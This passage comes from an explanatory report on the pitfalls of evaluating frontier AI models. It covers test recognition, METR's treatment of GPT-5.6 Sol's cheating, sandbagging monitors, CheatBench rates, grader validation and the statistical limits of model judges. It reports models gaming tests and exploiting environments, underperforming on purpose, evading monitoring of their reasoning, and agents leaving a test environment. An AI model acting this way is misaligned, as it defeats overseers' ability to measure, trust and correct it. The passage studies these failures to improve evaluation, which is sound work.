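Reversed items reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Meyer and colleagues' formulas show why these items offer little protection against faked answers. A model can appear calm by answering 2 to "I worry about things" and 4 to "I keep my cool". This gives it a trait score of 2 and a response bias of 0, the same scores a calm model would get. A builder who used reversed items to reduce bias in a questionnaire on small models could therefore still get a misleading result from a larger one.

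#### Making tests harder to recognise

Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from real user requests and software projects. Manek recommends paying close attention to the surface properties of prompts, because making a task more complicated may do little to hide that it is a test. Evaluators also need to check realism on the target model, since a frontier model may recognise a test that no small model does. They can ask the target model to tell real transcripts from invented ones, as Needham and colleagues did. If it can, the scenarios aren't realistic enough, but even if it can't, it may still notice cues that it doesn't report.

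Evaluators also check a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, which works only if the reasoning is complete and candid. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it, and quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. A transcript without remarks about testing is therefore weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real.

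A more direct approach is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Devbunova reports that Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then found an internal direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. An evaluator with access to a frontier model's internals could compare the model's behaviour with and without such a direction. But Hua and colleagues had trained the difference into their model, and a direction found in a frontier model might encode prompt layout instead.

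In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misconduct was overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR might become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It says that an evaluator can't determine whether this has happened with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

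### One model, three time horizons

A scoring rule that barely affects one model can determine the result for another, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

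| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

As measures of ability, the three rows rest on different assumptions about what would have happened if the model hadn't cheated. Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving it out assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. Excluding these attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, and the suite already had too few of them.

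Seven months earlier, whether cheating counted as failure or success had made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes if it counted as failure and about 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted as success. The second figure is 1.4 times the first and well within its margin of error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the second figure is at least 24 times the first. Someone who had validated the scoring rule on the older model would have had good reason to think the choice was minor.

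None of the three figures was robust, so METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That may well be right, but evaluators can't use a trend to detect a model that departs from it, and the other benchmarks may also have scoring problems.

The same thing could happen in the security battery. Suppose the new model passes 141 of the 150 capability items, but gets 12 of them by finding the hidden string without breaking into the system. If those 12 count as failures, the model has 129 passes, which is below the threshold of 135. If they are left out, it has passed 129 of 138, which is equivalent to about 140 of 150 and above the threshold. For a pilot model with 33 passes, one of them improper, the two methods give 32 and about 32.2.

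An improper pass may still be evidence of risk if the threshold concerns real intrusions, as with the reused password in the earlier example. Reporting all three totals lets readers take that into account.

#### How common is cheating?

The Center for AI Safety's *CheatBench* (2026) gives agents tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and office work, and plants opportunities to cheat in them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Because rates vary so widely among strong models from different developers, an evaluator can't use capability alone to estimate how much a model will cheat.

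*CheatBench* averages its rates across ten categories, and in software engineering it counts a task if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt, so these rates don't measure the share of ordinary benchmark results that come from cheating. A low rate shows only that the agent didn't take the planted opportunities, and a stronger model might find others.

The known rate can be much lower on an ordinary benchmark. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites Stein, Brown and colleagues' audit of Cybench, a set of security challenges, in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) were not genuine solutions. An error of that size would hardly matter when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it could decide a close comparison. The same paper describes an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. A Berkeley group built the agent to do this, so the result shows a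 weakness in the benchmark rather than a tendency in released models.

#### Transcript review

Evaluators look for cheating by searching transcripts automatically and then having people read the suspicious ones. METR's GPT-5-based monitor flagged 27 of 385 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs, and reviewers judged 14 of the 27 to be real cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of the known examples in a separate set. If that rate also held for the new model, the monitor would have missed about one case. But those examples came from other models, and somebody had already noticed them. A more capable model may cheat in ways that look like ordinary work to both the monitor and the reviewer.

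METR also searched for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Its monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. It flagged seven of 51 runs, and all seven were false alarms. Even if the 79% hit rate applies to real sandbagging, this result is compatible with sandbagging in up to about 7% of such runs. METR acknowledged that its evidence was weak and relied partly on its view that the model was too unreliable to mislead evaluators without leaving traces, an argument that gets weaker as models improve.

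Review is also slow. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, and several people check the flagged runs. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, which is longer than some testers now get with a model before release.

Clearer instructions can reduce cheating. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often models cheat, and Mantas Mazeika, a *CheatBench* researcher, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. But adding such an instruction changes the item, so evaluators should rerun some calibration models on the new version. The new wording may also make the test easier to recognise.

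Evaluators also need to check the test environment with each stronger model, because containment that held for earlier models may not hold for the next. In July 2026, agents under test left their test environment.

### Graders checked on weaker answers

Many tasks have no automatic check, so a person or another model has to judge the answers. Builders usually validate the grader by comparing its grades with experts' grades on a sample of answers from the calibration models. This validation may not carry over to a stronger model, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

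Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and rejects 95% of a weak model's wrong answers, because the mistakes are blatant, but only half of a strong model's. The weak model answers 40% of questions correctly and scores 43%. The strong model answers 80% correctly and scores 90%. The grader's agreement with the experts falls from 97% to 90%. That 90% is much less impressive than it looks, because a grader that accepted everything would agree with the experts on 80% of the strong model's answers. Graders can also reject correct answers, as SWE-bench Verified's tests did.

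Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, propose a more careful check for model judges. They treat the quality of an answer as the latent trait, θ, and use a version of item response theory for ratings with several levels:

P(rating is k or higher) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here β and α correspond to an item's difficulty and discrimination, and each rating level k has its own β. The researchers make small changes to the judge's instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and estimate α and the βs for each version. A judge passes the first stage if the results vary little between versions and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality reflects real differences between answers. The researchers compare a judge's estimates with those of human raters only after it passes this stage.

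This order makes sense, because a judge whose ratings change over a typo can't reliably match anyone else's. But a judge that misses the same subtle mistake every time could still pass the first stage. The method also needs answers at every level of quality. If the calibration models never wrote an answer that deserved the top rating, the builder has no data on when the judge gives it, and the target model's answers to the hardest items may all deserve that rating.

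Some recent evidence suggests that model judges are weakest where automatic checks don't exist. In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse than humans when METR's updated tests asked them to score philosophical arguments. The tests also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Relying on models to write and grade a battery for the next generation would therefore be a considerable risk.

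Automatic checks have a different weakness, which is that a program may pass every check and still be work that nobody would accept. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running a fixed set of checks.

#### Expert regrading and its cost

The best available check is for experts to regrade a random sample of the target model's answers, passes as well as failures, without knowing which model wrote them or what grade they received.

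A small sample of expert grades can correct a large number of model grades. Suppose a model judge passes 90% of 1,000 answers. Experts regrade a random 100 of them and pass 80, while the judge had passed 91 of those 100. The judge was too lenient by 11 points on this sample, so the corrected score is 79%. AIPW applied the same logic when it used the source models' predictions to adjust the average from a random sample.

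Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half. In that case, 100 expert grades combined with any number of the judge's grades are worth at most 200 expert grades alone.

The saving in expert grades depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's grades and the correct ones. With unlimited grades from the judge, the best correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ². Take a model that is right 90% of the time and a judge that grades 90% of its answers correctly. The judge is most useful if it catches every wrong answer and makes all its mistakes by rejecting right ones. Then ρ² is about 0.44, and 100 expert grades combined with the judge's give an estimate as precise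 as about 180 expert grades alone. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between right and wrong answers, ρ² is about 0.20, and the equivalent is only about 125. As the model's and the judge's accuracy both approach 100%, the best case approaches 200. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The result applies when each answer is either right or wrong and the judge's grades are correct no more often than the model's answers. The second condition is likely to hold at the frontier, where the new model may be better than every available judge. But it may not, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, especially if the judge has a worked solution or can run the model's code. The limit concerns how precisely an evaluator can measure a score, so a judge that is too inaccurate for that may still be useful for finding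 suspicious answers for experts to read.

Experts are also slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another on difficult questions. METR manually scored five attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at each of two programming tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, and the model failed all ten. Grading is fairly easy when the work is plainly unfinished, but it will be much harder when a model produces several weeks' worth of work that looks complete and the expert has to check it for hidden mistakes.
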